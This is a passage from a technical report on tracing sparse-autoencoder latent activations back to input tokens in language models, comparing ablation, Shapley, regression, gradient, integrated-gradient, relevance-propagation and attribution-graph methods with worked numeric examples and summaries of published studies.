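The number of orders grows quickly and exceeds three million for ten tokens. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the standard shortcut of sampling some orders at random and averaging the changes. This still takes a lot of compute, since every sampled order needs about one run per token. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects passages for a prompt, found leave-one-out scores a reasonable choice when compute was limited but worse than Shapley values when accuracy mattered more.

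### When both words are needed

The opposite case is a conjunction. Suppose the latent fires on "bank" only if the text contains both "river" and "flood", so the context supplies 3 when both are present and nothing otherwise. The full value of z is again 2.0.

| Measurement | "River" or "stream" is enough | "River" and "flood" are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| z, full text | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| z, one word removed | 2.0 | −1.0 |
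| z, both words removed | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 3.0 |
| Joint score of the pair | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Regression weight of each word | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Leave-one-out scores now overcount. Each word scores 3.0, for a sum of 6.0, but the context contributed only 3.0 in total. A joint score below the sum of the separate scores is a sign of a conjunction.

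The Shapley values and regression weights are identical in the two columns. They divide the credit sensibly, but they can't show whether one word is enough or the latent needs both, which a description of the latent has to include. The leave-one-out and pair tests are therefore worth running on the few tokens with the highest shares, since three or four tokens need only a handful of extra runs.

### Regression on random masks, as in ContextCite

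Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute a model's response as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a random mask that keeps or removes each source with equal probability.
3. Delete the removed sources, and measure the probability that the model gives its original response.
4. Convert the probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and suits a linear formula better.
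5. Repeat for 32 or more masks.
6. Fit a linear formula with LASSO, a kind of regression that sets small weights to zero. Each source's weight is its score.

In one example from ContextCite, 32 masks were enough for 98 sentences. A response usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of masks needed grows mainly with how many sentences matter. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out tests.

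When the target is a latent, we predict z and skip step 4, since z has no limits to begin with. Predicting the activation would be much worse. Removing half of the context at random will often silence the latent, and a long list of zeros can't show which masks came close to activating it. Several other details change:

- The current token stays in place in every run, unless we want to score it as a source of its own.
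- Fillers are better than deletions, because a random deletion moves the target by a different amount each time.
- ContextCite's LASSO penalty of 0.01 suits log-odds. Values of z can have a very different scale, so we should standardise them or choose the penalty by testing predictions on unused masks.
- One set of runs supplies z for every latent at every later position. Testing a thousand latents costs little more than testing one.

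If the target position is in the model's own response, the earlier part of the response should be among the sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a person's birth year, taken from the context, and then the person's age. The age follows from the sentence before it, so their method may find no source for it in the original context. The same could happen with a latent that fires on the age.

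Both redundancy and conjunction make the linear formula less accurate. In the "river" or "stream" case, the best formula is

z ≈ −0.25 + 1.5r + 1.5s

The formula predicts 2.75 with both words present, 1.25 with one and −0.25 with neither, while the true values are 2.0, 2.0 and −1.0. Every prediction is off by 0.75, even though the weights divide the credit fairly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information. They recommend holding out a few masks and checking how well the formula predicts the values for them.

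The problem grows with the number of copies. Under random masks, a copy affects the activation only when the mask has removed all the others. With k interchangeable copies and half of the tokens removed, each copy's weight is 3/2^(k−1), while its Shapley value is 3/k. Five copies would get about 0.19 each instead of 0.6, and LASSO might set all five to zero. Treating the copies as a single source gives it the full 3.0.

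We can also make the regression approximate Shapley values by giving most weight to masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the sources, which is called Kernel SHAP. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all masks equally was better at identifying the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of the response, especially with few masks. I don't expect this to hold for a latent that responds to a word repeated throughout a text.

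### Context that suppresses a latent

The suppressing word that lowered z from 3.5 to 1.5 in the truncation example has a leave-one-out score of −2.0. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* sets negative scores to zero before converting scores to shares. This works for finding supporting text, but it would hide every word that suppresses a latent.

Strong suppression is harder to notice, because the latent doesn't fire. A word that contributes −4.0 would take z to −0.5, and the text would never appear among the latent's top examples. To find such words, we have to look at positions where the latent should fire but doesn't, and test whether removing a word makes it fire. Here too we should measure z rather than the activation.

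Here too, the result depends on how a token is removed. In the web-address example from GPT-2 small, "twitter" suppressed a latent by drawing attention away from "://". Blocking "twitter" before the softmax returns that attention to the other tokens, and the latent's activation recovers. Setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax leaves "://" with the same reduced weight, so the latent stays suppressed and "twitter" may score close to zero.

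Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that ordinary, compatible context switches off many latents. They recorded the latents active on the noun in the sentence "This is a ___", then added up to five adjectives in front of the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, even though the phrase still described the same kind of object (a yellow shovel is still a shovel). The share rose with more adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The team used 200 sequences of phrases and models from four families, including Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

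They then examined the pre-activations of the lost latents. They counted a pre-activation as near zero if it was within the latent's JumpReLU threshold of zero, or within 0.1 for autoencoders without a threshold, and as negative if it was below that range. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that their autoencoder had detected in an earlier layer were near zero at the noun, and few were negative. Most other Gemma autoencoders gave a similar result. In Mistral-7B, almost all such latents were negative. In GPT-2 small, neither group was large, possibly because its TopK autoencoders can switch off a latent with a clearly positive pre-activation when enough other latents have higher ones.

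Bolik and colleagues interpret the near-zero values as a sign that the noun's vector no longer points in the latent's direction, rather than that an opposing contribution cancels it. This is plausible, but the final value of z can't establish it, because the result is zero whether a contribution of 3.0 disappears or another of −3.0 cancels it. Adding an adjective also moves the noun and separates it from "a", so the adjective's meaning may not explain the whole loss. Inserting a neutral word in the same place would help separate these effects. The team tested interference between latents and found that it could explain only part of the pattern.

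For attribution, the result is a reason to include adjectives and other harmless-looking words among the candidates.

### Choosing units and substitutes

Words are usually better units than tokens. A tokenizer may split a rare name into four pieces, and replacing one piece leaves a fragment that the model can often complete from the other three. Each piece then scores close to zero, for the same reason that "river" and "stream" did. Replacing the whole word avoids this, and a fixed phrase such as "climate change" can work as one unit.

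Testing whole sentences takes fewer runs than testing individual words and leaves more natural text, but it can't identify the word responsible. A practical compromise is to score sentences first, then test the words in the few that score highest. This can miss a cause spread across sentences, so it helps to remove the low-scoring sentences together and check that z stays about the same.

Regression also predicts less accurately when the sources are single words instead of sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. They suggest that a response may depend on many words, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Conjunctions make this worse, because a mask that removes half of the words breaks up most phrases. Removing 10% or 20% of the words at a time keeps more phrases intact, but such a mask rarely removes every copy of a repeated word.

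Using more masks improves attribution, but with diminishing returns. *TokenShapley* (2025) compared methods for finding the sentences behind answers to 1,000 questions. ContextCite's F1 score rose from 0.329 with 8 masks to 0.405 with 64, but only to 0.412 with 256. The paper's own method, which calculates Shapley values for tokens, scored 0.417. On this task, going from 8 masks to 64 raised ContextCite's score far more than switching to the paper's method would have.

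More substitutes are needed when their z values vary more. Suppose five substitutes for "river" give z values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.9. The average is 1.0, so "river" scores 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.5. The last value came from "stream", which keeps the meaning we wanted to remove. Without it, the score is about 3.0 and the standard error falls below 0.1. It is reasonable to drop a substitute because it means the same as the original word, but not merely because its value is inconvenient, so it is best to decide which meanings to exclude before measuring z.

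Five to ten substitutes are a sensible start for an important word. If the standard error is large compared with the difference in effect between two source tokens, we need more substitutes before ranking one token above the other. The individual values are also worth keeping, because a substitute that leaves z unchanged is evidence about what the latent responds to.

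## Gradient times activation

A gradient can estimate all the leave-one-out scores from the original run, without a new run for each word. The gradient of z with respect to a vector lists, for each entry of the vector, the rate at which z changes as that entry changes. Software for training neural networks computes this gradient in a backward pass, which starts from z and works back through the layers.

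### Deriving the score

Let v_j be the vector at source position j, for example the token's embedding, and let g_j be the gradient of z with respect to v_j. For a small change δ in the vector,

z(v_j + δ) ≈ z(v_j) + δ · g_j

Removing the source is a large change, but we can put it into the same formula. Setting δ = −v_j turns the vector into zeros, and the estimated fall in z is

score(j) = v_j · g_j

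*DEPARA* (2020), which uses this kind of product to compare trained networks, also describes it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact if z is linear in v_j. If the slope changes between the real vector and zero, the estimate can be badly wrong, and this causes most of the failures below.

Suppose "river" has the vector (2, −1) and the gradient there is (2, 1). Its score is 4 − 1 = 3.0, which matches its contribution in the running example. Adding the absolute values of the two products would give 5.0. Some methods use only the gradient's size, about 2.2 here, which doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered z.

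The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model once on the text, and store v_j for every source position.
2. Compute z at the target position, stopping before the threshold.
3. Run one backward pass from z to get g_j for every position.
4. At each position, multiply v_j and g_j entry by entry and add the products, keeping their signs.
5. If a word spans several tokens, add their scores.

Any position after the target should score exactly zero because of the causal mask, so any other value points to a bug.

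For one latent in a text of 1,000 tokens, gradient times activation takes two passes, while leave-one-out tests take about 1,000 runs. This advantage shrinks when we study many latents, because each latent needs its own backward pass, while one ablated run gives z for all of them. For 1,000 latents in a text of 20 tokens, ablation takes fewer passes.

### Embeddings, middle layers and upstream latents

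The formula works for any vector inside the model, and the choice of vector changes what the score means.

Scores at the token embeddings indicate which word mattered, because no attention layer has mixed information between positions yet. The linear estimate also has the most chances to fail here, because the gradient passes through every layer below the autoencoder. In GPT-2, the input vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so multiplying the gradient by the position vector alone estimates how much the latent depends on the token's position number.

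When the source is the residual stream at a middle layer, fewer layers lie between it and the latent than when the source is the token embeddings, so the estimate is usually better. However, the score belongs to a position, which may hold information from an earlier word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, using phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model has to choose between "have" and "has". One neuron associated with plural nouns had an attribution score of 0.112 at the noun ("secretaries") and 0.039 at the preposition after it ("near"). The word "near" is neither singular nor plural, so the information at that position presumably came from the noun through attention. A table of middle-layer scores would list "near" as an influence on the verb, and a reader might wrongly conclude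 that prepositions matter.

At the layer where the autoencoder reads the residual stream, the target position gets the whole score and every other position gets zero, whatever caused the activation. Scores at several layers between the embeddings and this one show roughly when the information moved. To find the token that introduced it, we need the scores at the embeddings.

**Upstream latents.** If a second autoencoder reads an earlier layer, we can divide each position's score among that autoencoder's latents. It rebuilds the vector as a sum of latent activations f_k times decoder directions d_k, plus a bias and an error, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The score of latent k at position j is

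f_k × (d_k · g_j)

The scores of the latents, the bias and the error add up to the score of the whole position. A high score for a "river" latent at a comma shows that the comma holds information about the river. The error's score is worth reporting too, because a large one means the named latents explain only a small part of the effect.

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, developed this approach. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the method scores latents by their effect on the model's output and keeps the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. It treats the same latent at two positions as two units and can include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as another unit. To explain a latent, we also multiply gradients by activations, but we start the backward pass from z.

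Gao and colleagues also ranked latents by activation times gradient for chosen outputs. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 131,072 latents, they quickly found a profanity latent this way. Setting that latent to negative values made the model swear much less, though the model still sometimes copied profanity from the prompt.

Scores from different layers should not be added. If a "river" latent in layer 3 acts through a "river bank" latent in layer 8, both scores include the same influence. Blocking the gradient at the units in between leaves only each source's direct effect.

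### Thresholds

The backward pass has to start from the pre-activation z because an inactive latent's activation has a gradient of zero, even if one word is strongly suppressing the latent.

The gradient is also misleading for an active JumpReLU latent. Above the threshold, the activation equals z, so its gradient is the same as z's and doesn't show how close the latent is to switching off. To predict whether removing a word would switch it off, we can subtract the word's score from z and compare the result with the threshold. For "muddy" in the running example, the result is 2.0, just below the threshold of 2.2. For a TopK latent, we compare the result with the smallest value in the top k, though removing a word can change that value too.

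### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope of z can be zero even when the context matters a great deal. In the earlier example where either "river" or "stream" is enough to activate the latent,

z = 1.0 + min(3, 3r + 3s) − 2.0

With both words present, 3r + 3s is 6, which is above the limit of 3. A small change in either word has no effect, so both gradients are zero and both words score zero. Researchers call this saturation. Both words also scored zero in the leave-one-out tests, so agreement between the two methods does not rule out this error.

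Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, measure the slope along the whole path from a baseline to the real input. With v′ as the baseline, a source's score is

IG(j) = (v_j − v′_j) · ∫₀¹ g_j(v′ + α(v − v′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and all the sources move together.

For "river" and "stream", we keep "bank" in place and raise both words from 0 to 1, so r = s = α. The context then supplies min(3, 6α). The slope with respect to r is 3 until α reaches 1/2, where the context reaches its limit, and 0 after that:

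IG(river) = (1 − 0) × (∫₀^½ 3 dα + ∫_½^1 0 dα) = 1.5

"Stream" also gets 1.5, and the two scores add up to the 3.0 that the context contributed. The scores always sum to the difference in z between the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

Completeness also helps us check the calculation. In practice, we replace the integral with an average over a number of steps. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the slope is 3 at the first two and 0 at the rest. Each word gets 1.2, and the total is 2.4 instead of 3.0. The shortfall suggests that we need more steps. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives the usual number of passes as roughly 50 to 300, though Arora and colleagues used only 10 steps. For a short text, integrated gradients can therefore take more computation than leave-one-out tests.

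Suppose instead that the latent needs both "river" and "flood", and that the context supplies max(0, 3r + 3f − 3), where f is 1 when "flood" is present. At the real input, the slope is 3 for each word, so gradient times activation gives each a score of 3.0 and overcounts. Along the path, the slope is 0 for the first half and 3 for the second, so integrated gradients give 1.5 each. These are the same scores as in the redundant case, just as Shapley values were the same in both. Comparing the two methods separates the cases:

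| Score of each context word | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Real latents won't follow these formulas exactly, but a word whose integrated-gradients score is much larger than its gradient-times-activation score is worth testing for redundancy.

Integrated gradients depends on the path as well as the endpoints. Arora and colleagues describe several versions for sources inside the model, which do not necessarily keep the original method's guarantees. In their account, the *Sparse Feature Circuits* version moves one unit from its baseline to its real value while the others keep their real values. If we moved "river" this way and left "stream" in place, the context would supply 3.0 all along the path, and "river" would score zero again. Moving the whole layer together avoids this.

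### Choosing a baseline

Setting δ = −v_j made zero the baseline. For any other baseline v′, the simple score becomes

score(j) = (v_j − v′_j) · g_j

The notes from Bau Lab list zeros, padding or mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Each baseline corresponds to a different comparison:

- **Zeros** need no second text. However, a vector of zeros is not a neutral word, and the model never receives one in normal use.
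- **An average embedding** compares the word with a typical one.
- **A counterfactual text** compares the word with a chosen alternative, such as "savings" in place of "river".

If "river" contributes 3.0 and "savings" would contribute −1.0, "river" scores 3.0 against a neutral filler and 4.0 against "savings". Both scores are correct, but they measure different comparisons. A counterfactual text must have the same number of tokens as the original so that the positions match. At the embedding layer, every word that the two texts share scores exactly zero, no matter how much it contributes. With "muddy savings bank" as the baseline, "muddy" scores zero even though it contributes 1.5 in both texts. Counterfactual baselines are therefore best for testing one suspected cause and poor for surveying the whole context.

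Arora and colleagues tested pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, using one sentence in each pair as the baseline for the other. They repeated the experiments with a zero baseline because in ordinary text we often don't know which contrast to test.

If we plan to check the scores by ablation, it is simplest to use the ablation replacement as the baseline, so that both methods estimate the same quantity. Changing the baseline for gradient times activation takes almost no extra compute, because g_j stays the same. Integrated gradients need a new set of passes for each baseline, because the path changes. With gradient times activation, we can also multiply g_j by every embedding in the vocabulary to estimate which substitutes for "river" would raise or lower z. Embeddings are far apart, so these estimates are only useful for choosing which substitutes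 to test in real runs.

Another difficulty is that text is discrete. A point halfway between a word's embedding and zero usually doesn't correspond to any word, and the model may behave strangely there. Bau Lab's notes describe a 2024 variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which takes a curved path that stays closer to real word embeddings. It did better than the straight path on tasks such as sentiment classification.

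### Normalisation and softmax

Language models rescale each vector before passing it to a layer. In Llama models, RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling the vector barely changes the layer's input. This can make gradient times activation fail completely.

Suppose the source's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and an attention head divides it by its length (a constant multiple of the root mean square) and passes on five times the first entry of the result. The source then contributes 5 × 3/5 = 3.0 to z. The gradient of that contribution with respect to the vector is (0.64, −0.48), so gradient times activation gives the source a score of 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, despite its contribution of 3.0.

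The gradient is correct, since shrinking the vector slightly has no effect once the normalisation restores its length. But the gradient can't predict the effect of removing the vector entirely. In a full model, later layers add other vectors to the same residual stream, so the score is rarely exactly zero, but the normalisation can still make it much too small.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline have a related problem. The normalised vector stays nearly constant until α is very close to zero, so ten evenly spaced steps may miss the tiny part of the path where most of the change can happen. A counterfactual baseline helps because the vector's direction then changes along the path.

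The softmax in attention also distorts the attribution scores. The slope of an attention weight A with respect to its own attention score is A(1 − A). If a head gives "river" a weight of 0.99, the slope is about 0.01, so the gradient implies that the weight can barely change, even though deleting "river" would send all of that attention elsewhere. At a weight of 0.6, the slope is 0.24, and the attribution score of "river" combines the content it supplied with its effect on the attention other words received.

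### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation replaces the troublesome gradients with simpler rules. The forward pass stays the same, so z keeps its real value, and only the backward pass changes. Arora and colleagues use four rules:

| Operation | What it does | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divides a vector by its root mean square | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Attention | Adds up value vectors using attention weights | Treat the weights as constants (frozen attention) |
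| SiLU, inside the MLP | Multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1 | Treat sigmoid(x) as a constant |
| Gating, inside the MLP | Multiplies two vectors entry by entry | Halve the gradient |

In the example with the vector (3, 4), holding the length at 5 gives a gradient of (1, 0) and a score of 3.0, which is the true contribution. The SiLU rule fixes a similar problem. Near x = −1.28, SiLU's output is about −0.28 but its curve is flat, so ordinary gradient times activation would give the input a score of about zero.

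The last rule prevents double counting. If an MLP multiplies p by q, gradient times activation gives each of them a score of pq, so the scores add up to twice the output. This is the same overcounting as in the "river" and "flood" example. Halving the gradient splits the output equally between p and q, as integrated gradients would for a simple product.

Arora and colleagues prove that under these rules the scores are complete without any integration, so one backward pass is enough. When the target is a latent, the scores of all the positions should add up to w · x, the pre-activation before the autoencoder's biases, which is 5.5 in the running example. If the model's own layers have biases, as GPT-2's do, the token scores will not include their contribution. A word that acts only by redirecting attention gets a score of zero, because the rules hold the attention weights constant.

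Relevance propagation was already popular for image models. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues traced relevance back from chosen hidden units, much as we trace it from a latent. For a photograph of a bee-eater, they traced the relevance of a unit they labelled "animal on branch" back to earlier units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

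### Results from neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues compared the rules with integrated gradients on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, using 300 sentence pairs to calculate scores and 40 others for testing. They kept the highest-scoring units, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the highest-scoring units to see whether the preference disappeared. They ran both tests on the original model, so the simplified backward pass affected only the choice of units.

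Relevance propagation was better in almost all settings, and it needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The benefit was much smaller for autoencoder latents, with a slight gain when the autoencoder was applied to the MLP's output and none when it was applied to the residual stream. This report's examples have used residual-stream autoencoders, so the result gives little reason to expect a large improvement for them.

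A second comparison is also less favourable to the special rules. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, relevance propagation and ordinary gradients with a counterfactual baseline both had an average error of 0.08, while the best version of integrated gradients had 0.10. The comparison doesn't show which rules helped, because it replaces them all at once, and a good baseline may already avoid some of the trouble with normalisation.

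These experiments measured how internal units affect the choice of a word, while we want to know how source tokens affect a latent. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, applies these rules to the attention, the SiLU and the products, and extends the calculation to input tokens by including them in its graphs. It starts from the model's most likely next words, so its scores still measure effects on the output. I would use relevance propagation by default for a first look at long texts, mostly because it takes little compute and its scores are additive, and run integrated gradients on cases where redundancy seems likely.

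### From latents to tokens in a clinical model

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trace attributions from autoencoder latents back to the input. They converted patient records from an Alzheimer's study, including test scores, blood pressure and living situation, into text and trained ModernBERT to classify the patients. The autoencoder takes the activations of ModernBERT's last layer as input. ModernBERT processes text in both directions, so a latent at one position can also depend on later words.

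The method first gives each latent i an importance ψ_i for the diagnosis. It then applies the chain rule:

Φ_k = Σ_i ψ_i × (∂a_i/∂x) × (∂x/∂x_input,k)

Here a_i is the latent's activation, x is the vector that the autoencoder reads, and x_input,k is one entry of the input embeddings. To explain a single latent, we can set its ψ to 1 and all the others to 0. As printed, the formula gives a slope rather than a contribution because it doesn't multiply by the input. It also differentiates the activation, so inactive latents don't affect the result. An appendix describes a version that uses the decoder directions instead of the encoder's gradient. Its scores can differ because the encoder determines which inputs activate a latent.

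The team calculated attributions with six methods, including gradient times activation and integrated gradients, then trained another network to combine them into one explanation. They judged explanations mainly by how stable they were under small changes to the input and how strongly the scores concentrated on a few entries (sparseness). For the Alzheimer's class in the two-way task, adding the autoencoder lowered the combined explanation's input instability from 5.05 to 1.62.

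That improvement is hard to interpret because the combining network's training objective includes the same measures of stability and sparseness. (The objective as printed would reward instability, which is probably an error in the formula.) For gradient times activation alone, the autoencoder barely changed instability, from 5.61 to 5.63, and lowered sparseness from 0.33 to 0.20. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder mainly helps methods that learn their explanations.

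Stability and sparseness are also weak evidence that an attribution is correct. A method that always highlighted the first word of a record would be perfectly stable and very sparse, but useless. Neither measure tests whether deleting a highlighted word changes a latent or the diagnosis.

The team also asked ChatGPT to interpret the highest-scoring half of the tokens. It found recognisable signs of cognitive impairment in the versions that used the autoencoder, and mostly artefacts such as instruction counts in the version without it. This is some evidence that the autoencoder versions select words that are more meaningful to a reader, but it doesn't show that those words caused the latents to fire, since a language model can produce a plausible medical interpretation of many selections from a medical record. The team leaves evaluation by clinicians to future work. The study shows that the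 calculation from latents back to input tokens is practical, but its accuracy for any particular latent is still unknown.

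## Tracing the activation back through attention

Unlike a truncation test, the attention weights from the original run can show how much each mention of a repeated word contributed. If we hold those weights constant, we can calculate each source position's share of the pre-activation z without changing the text.

### Direct feature attribution

The calculation is simplest for an autoencoder that reads an attention layer's output. Kissane and colleagues place the outputs of all the heads at one position end to end in a single vector, before the layer's output matrix mixes them, and train the autoencoder on that vector. A latent's encoder direction then consists of one slice per head. If w_h is the slice for head h, the pre-activation at target position i is

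z = Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h × (w_h · v_j^h) + b

where A_ij^h is the attention weight from i to source position j, v_j^h is the value vector there, and b gathers the biases. Every term belongs to one head and one source position. Adding the terms for position j over all the heads gives that position's score, and adding the terms for head h over all the positions gives that head's score. Kissane and colleagues use the name direct feature attribution for both.

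The position scores sum exactly to z − b. This is gradient times activation again, with the value vectors as the sources. The gradient of z with respect to v_j^h is A_ij^h × w_h, which doesn't depend on v_j^h, so the estimate has no error as long as the attention weights are held constant.

For a residual-stream autoencoder, the method needs two changes. We compute w_h by multiplying the encoder direction by the transpose of head h's output matrix, and we add a separate score for the residual vector at the target position before the attention layer. We attribute that score to the position, not just to the current token.

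For the running example, suppose that one head carries all the context in "muddy river bank". From "bank", it gives a weight of 0.6 to "river" and 0.3 to "muddy", and the product w_h · v_j is 5.0 at both positions. The remaining 0.1 goes to positions that supply nothing. Direct feature attribution then gives

- "river": 0.6 × 5.0 = 3.0
- "muddy": 0.3 × 5.0 = 1.5

"Bank" adds 1.0 through the residual stream and the bias subtracts 2.0, so z is 3.5, as before. A plot of the attention weights shows only the first factor in each product. A position can receive a lot of attention and still contribute nothing to the latent.

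### Induction latents in GPT-2 Small

An induction head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, and copies that token's content. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in layer 5 that depends on such a head. It fires on the second occurrence of a token if a hyphen followed the first, and it raises the probability that a hyphen comes next. The earlier hyphen gets the highest position score. The latent's decoder direction has one slice per head, and most of its magnitude is in the slice for a known induction head in that layer.

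Many latents in layer 3 of the same model also fire on repeated tokens, but their highest position score goes to the earlier copy of the token rather than to the token after it. The top examples for the two kinds of latent could look similar, but the position scores distinguish them.

Kissane and colleagues give the most thorough measurements for a smaller model, GELU-2L, which has two layers. The latent for a coming "board", from the "blackboard" example, belongs to this model. Over 10 million tokens, one induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in its attributions. The team also measured how much of the variance came from the expected source tokens:

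| Latent | Expected source tokens | All activations | Strong activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "board" is likely to come next | Earlier "board" | More than half | Over 99.9% (activation above 5) |
| Inside a question that starts with "Which" | "Which" | More than half | Over 95% (above 2) |
| In a text about pets | "dog", "pet", "canine" and similar words | More than half | Over 90% (above 2) |

The "Which" latent draws on several heads, and three of them each account for more than 10% of the variance, so looking at one head at a time would miss part of its input. For all three latents, weaker activations have more mixed sources. An explanation based on a latent's strongest examples may therefore be wrong for a text where the latent fires weakly, so it is worth calculating the position scores for that text separately.

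### Continuing to earlier layers

In a two-layer model, the vector at "board" has passed through only one layer before the last attention layer reads it. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, each source position has been through ten layers and may hold information from many earlier tokens. Kissane and colleagues deal with this by repeating the procedure, which they call recursive direct feature attribution:

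1. Split z by source position, and choose a position with a high score.
2. Hold the normalisation factor constant, and split the vector at that position into the latents of a residual-stream autoencoder, plus its bias and error.
3. Choose one of those latents, and split its input into the token embedding, the position vector and the output of each earlier attention and MLP layer.
4. Split the output of an important attention layer into latents, choose one, and return to step 1 with the source position as the new target.

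Repeating the split can change which word seems to matter most. In the running example, suppose an early head copied information from "muddy" to the position of "river", and this information supplies 1.0 of the 5.0 there. The 3.0 from that position then divides into 2.4 from the word "river" and 0.6 from "muddy". In total, "muddy" supplies 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, nearly as much as the 2.4 from "river".

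In one example from Kissane and colleagues, GPT-2 Small processes "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", and a layer-10 latent is active on the last token. The position of "is" scores 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11. Tracing further back from "is" leads to a layer-2 latent that fires on the token after "Dave". They conclude that the model routes information about Dave through "is" to the end of the sentence.

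The numbers are better evidence that this route exists than that it matters. At "is", the largest term is the autoencoder's error, at 0.13. The latent that leads back to "Dave" contributes 0.06, or about 12% of the position's score, and its largest input comes from an MLP layer, where this method has to stop. Because a chain of plausible latents may account for very little of z, anyone who follows one branch at each step should record what share of z the chain still accounts for at the end.

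### MLP layers

An MLP layer's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so freezing attention is not enough to trace z through it. Two common solutions are to approximate the MLP near the real input and to replace it with something easier to trace.

**Local linearisation** uses the slope of the MLP. Suppose a residual-stream autoencoder reads the vector after the MLP has added its output, so that z depends on w · (x + MLP(x)). Let J be the matrix of slopes of the MLP's output with respect to its input x. For small changes in x, the latent behaves as if its encoder direction were

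w′ = w + Jᵀw

and we can use w′ instead of w in direct feature attribution at the attention layer below. Going back through several MLPs means repeating this at each one, and the errors can accumulate.

The slopes are specific to one text, so each new text needs a new w′. They can also miss a word that keeps a neuron off, for the same reason that gradients miss words whose effect has saturated. Relevance propagation avoids some of the problems with slopes.

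**Transcoders** replace the MLP. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, use transcoders for the MLPs of GPT-2 Small and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. An upstream latent with activation f and decoder direction d then adds

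f × (w · d)

to the pre-activation of a later transcoder latent at the same position. The product w · d depends only on the weights, so it is the same in every text, which is not true of the slopes in J. If attention carries the information from another position, the formula also includes the attention weight and the head's matrices.

Ge and colleagues test this on a latent in the second attention layer that fires inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a latent for the opening bracket supplies 104% of the activation at "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". The figure for "3" is much higher because a closing bracket comes before it, and a latent for closing brackets subtracts from the total.

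### Attribution graphs

Connecting all the active latents in this way gives an attribution graph. Ge and colleagues prove that the activation at the end of such a graph equals the sum of the scores of its starting points, which are the token embeddings, the position vectors and the autoencoders' errors. Researchers often start from the model's next word and trace backwards. To explain a latent, we start from the latent itself:

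1. Run the text with transcoders in place of the MLPs, and keep each transcoder's error as a separate term.
2. Hold the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the set of active latents constant.
3. Run one backward pass from the target latent's pre-activation.
4. Multiply each starting point's value by its gradient, and add up the scores for each input token.

Latents with small scores make the graph hard to read, so most methods remove them. Ge and colleagues remove them during the backward pass by stopping propagation through any latent whose score is below a threshold. In their test on 20 sentences where the model had to choose between two names, this kept more of the model's preference than removing the same number of latents after the pass.

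Reconstruction errors are the main obstacle to tracing an activation back to its source tokens. An error in a middle layer belongs to a token position but has no label, and it can contain information from any earlier token. Ge and colleagues remove the errors because no one can interpret them, but acknowledge that the errors help the model's performance. For attribution, it is better to keep the errors and report their total contribution.

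Kamath and colleagues encountered this limit with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. They traced the answer "B" back to latents that mark the correct option, but errors prevented them from seeing the inputs from other positions, so they could not establish how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

When a graph skips layers, a single edge can combine many paths through attention heads. With 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or bypass them all at each layer, so a latent in layer 2 can reach one in layer 6 by 13⁴ = 28,561 routes. The edge between the two latents adds up all of these routes without showing which heads mattered. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then divides into a part for each head, a part for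 the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream.

That choice suits residual-stream latents, but it has two drawbacks. The MLP parts are no longer linear, so they apply only to the text being analyzed. The edges also use the target latent's decoder direction instead of its encoder direction, so they don't add up to z. To explain z, we should use the encoder direction for the last step.

### DePass

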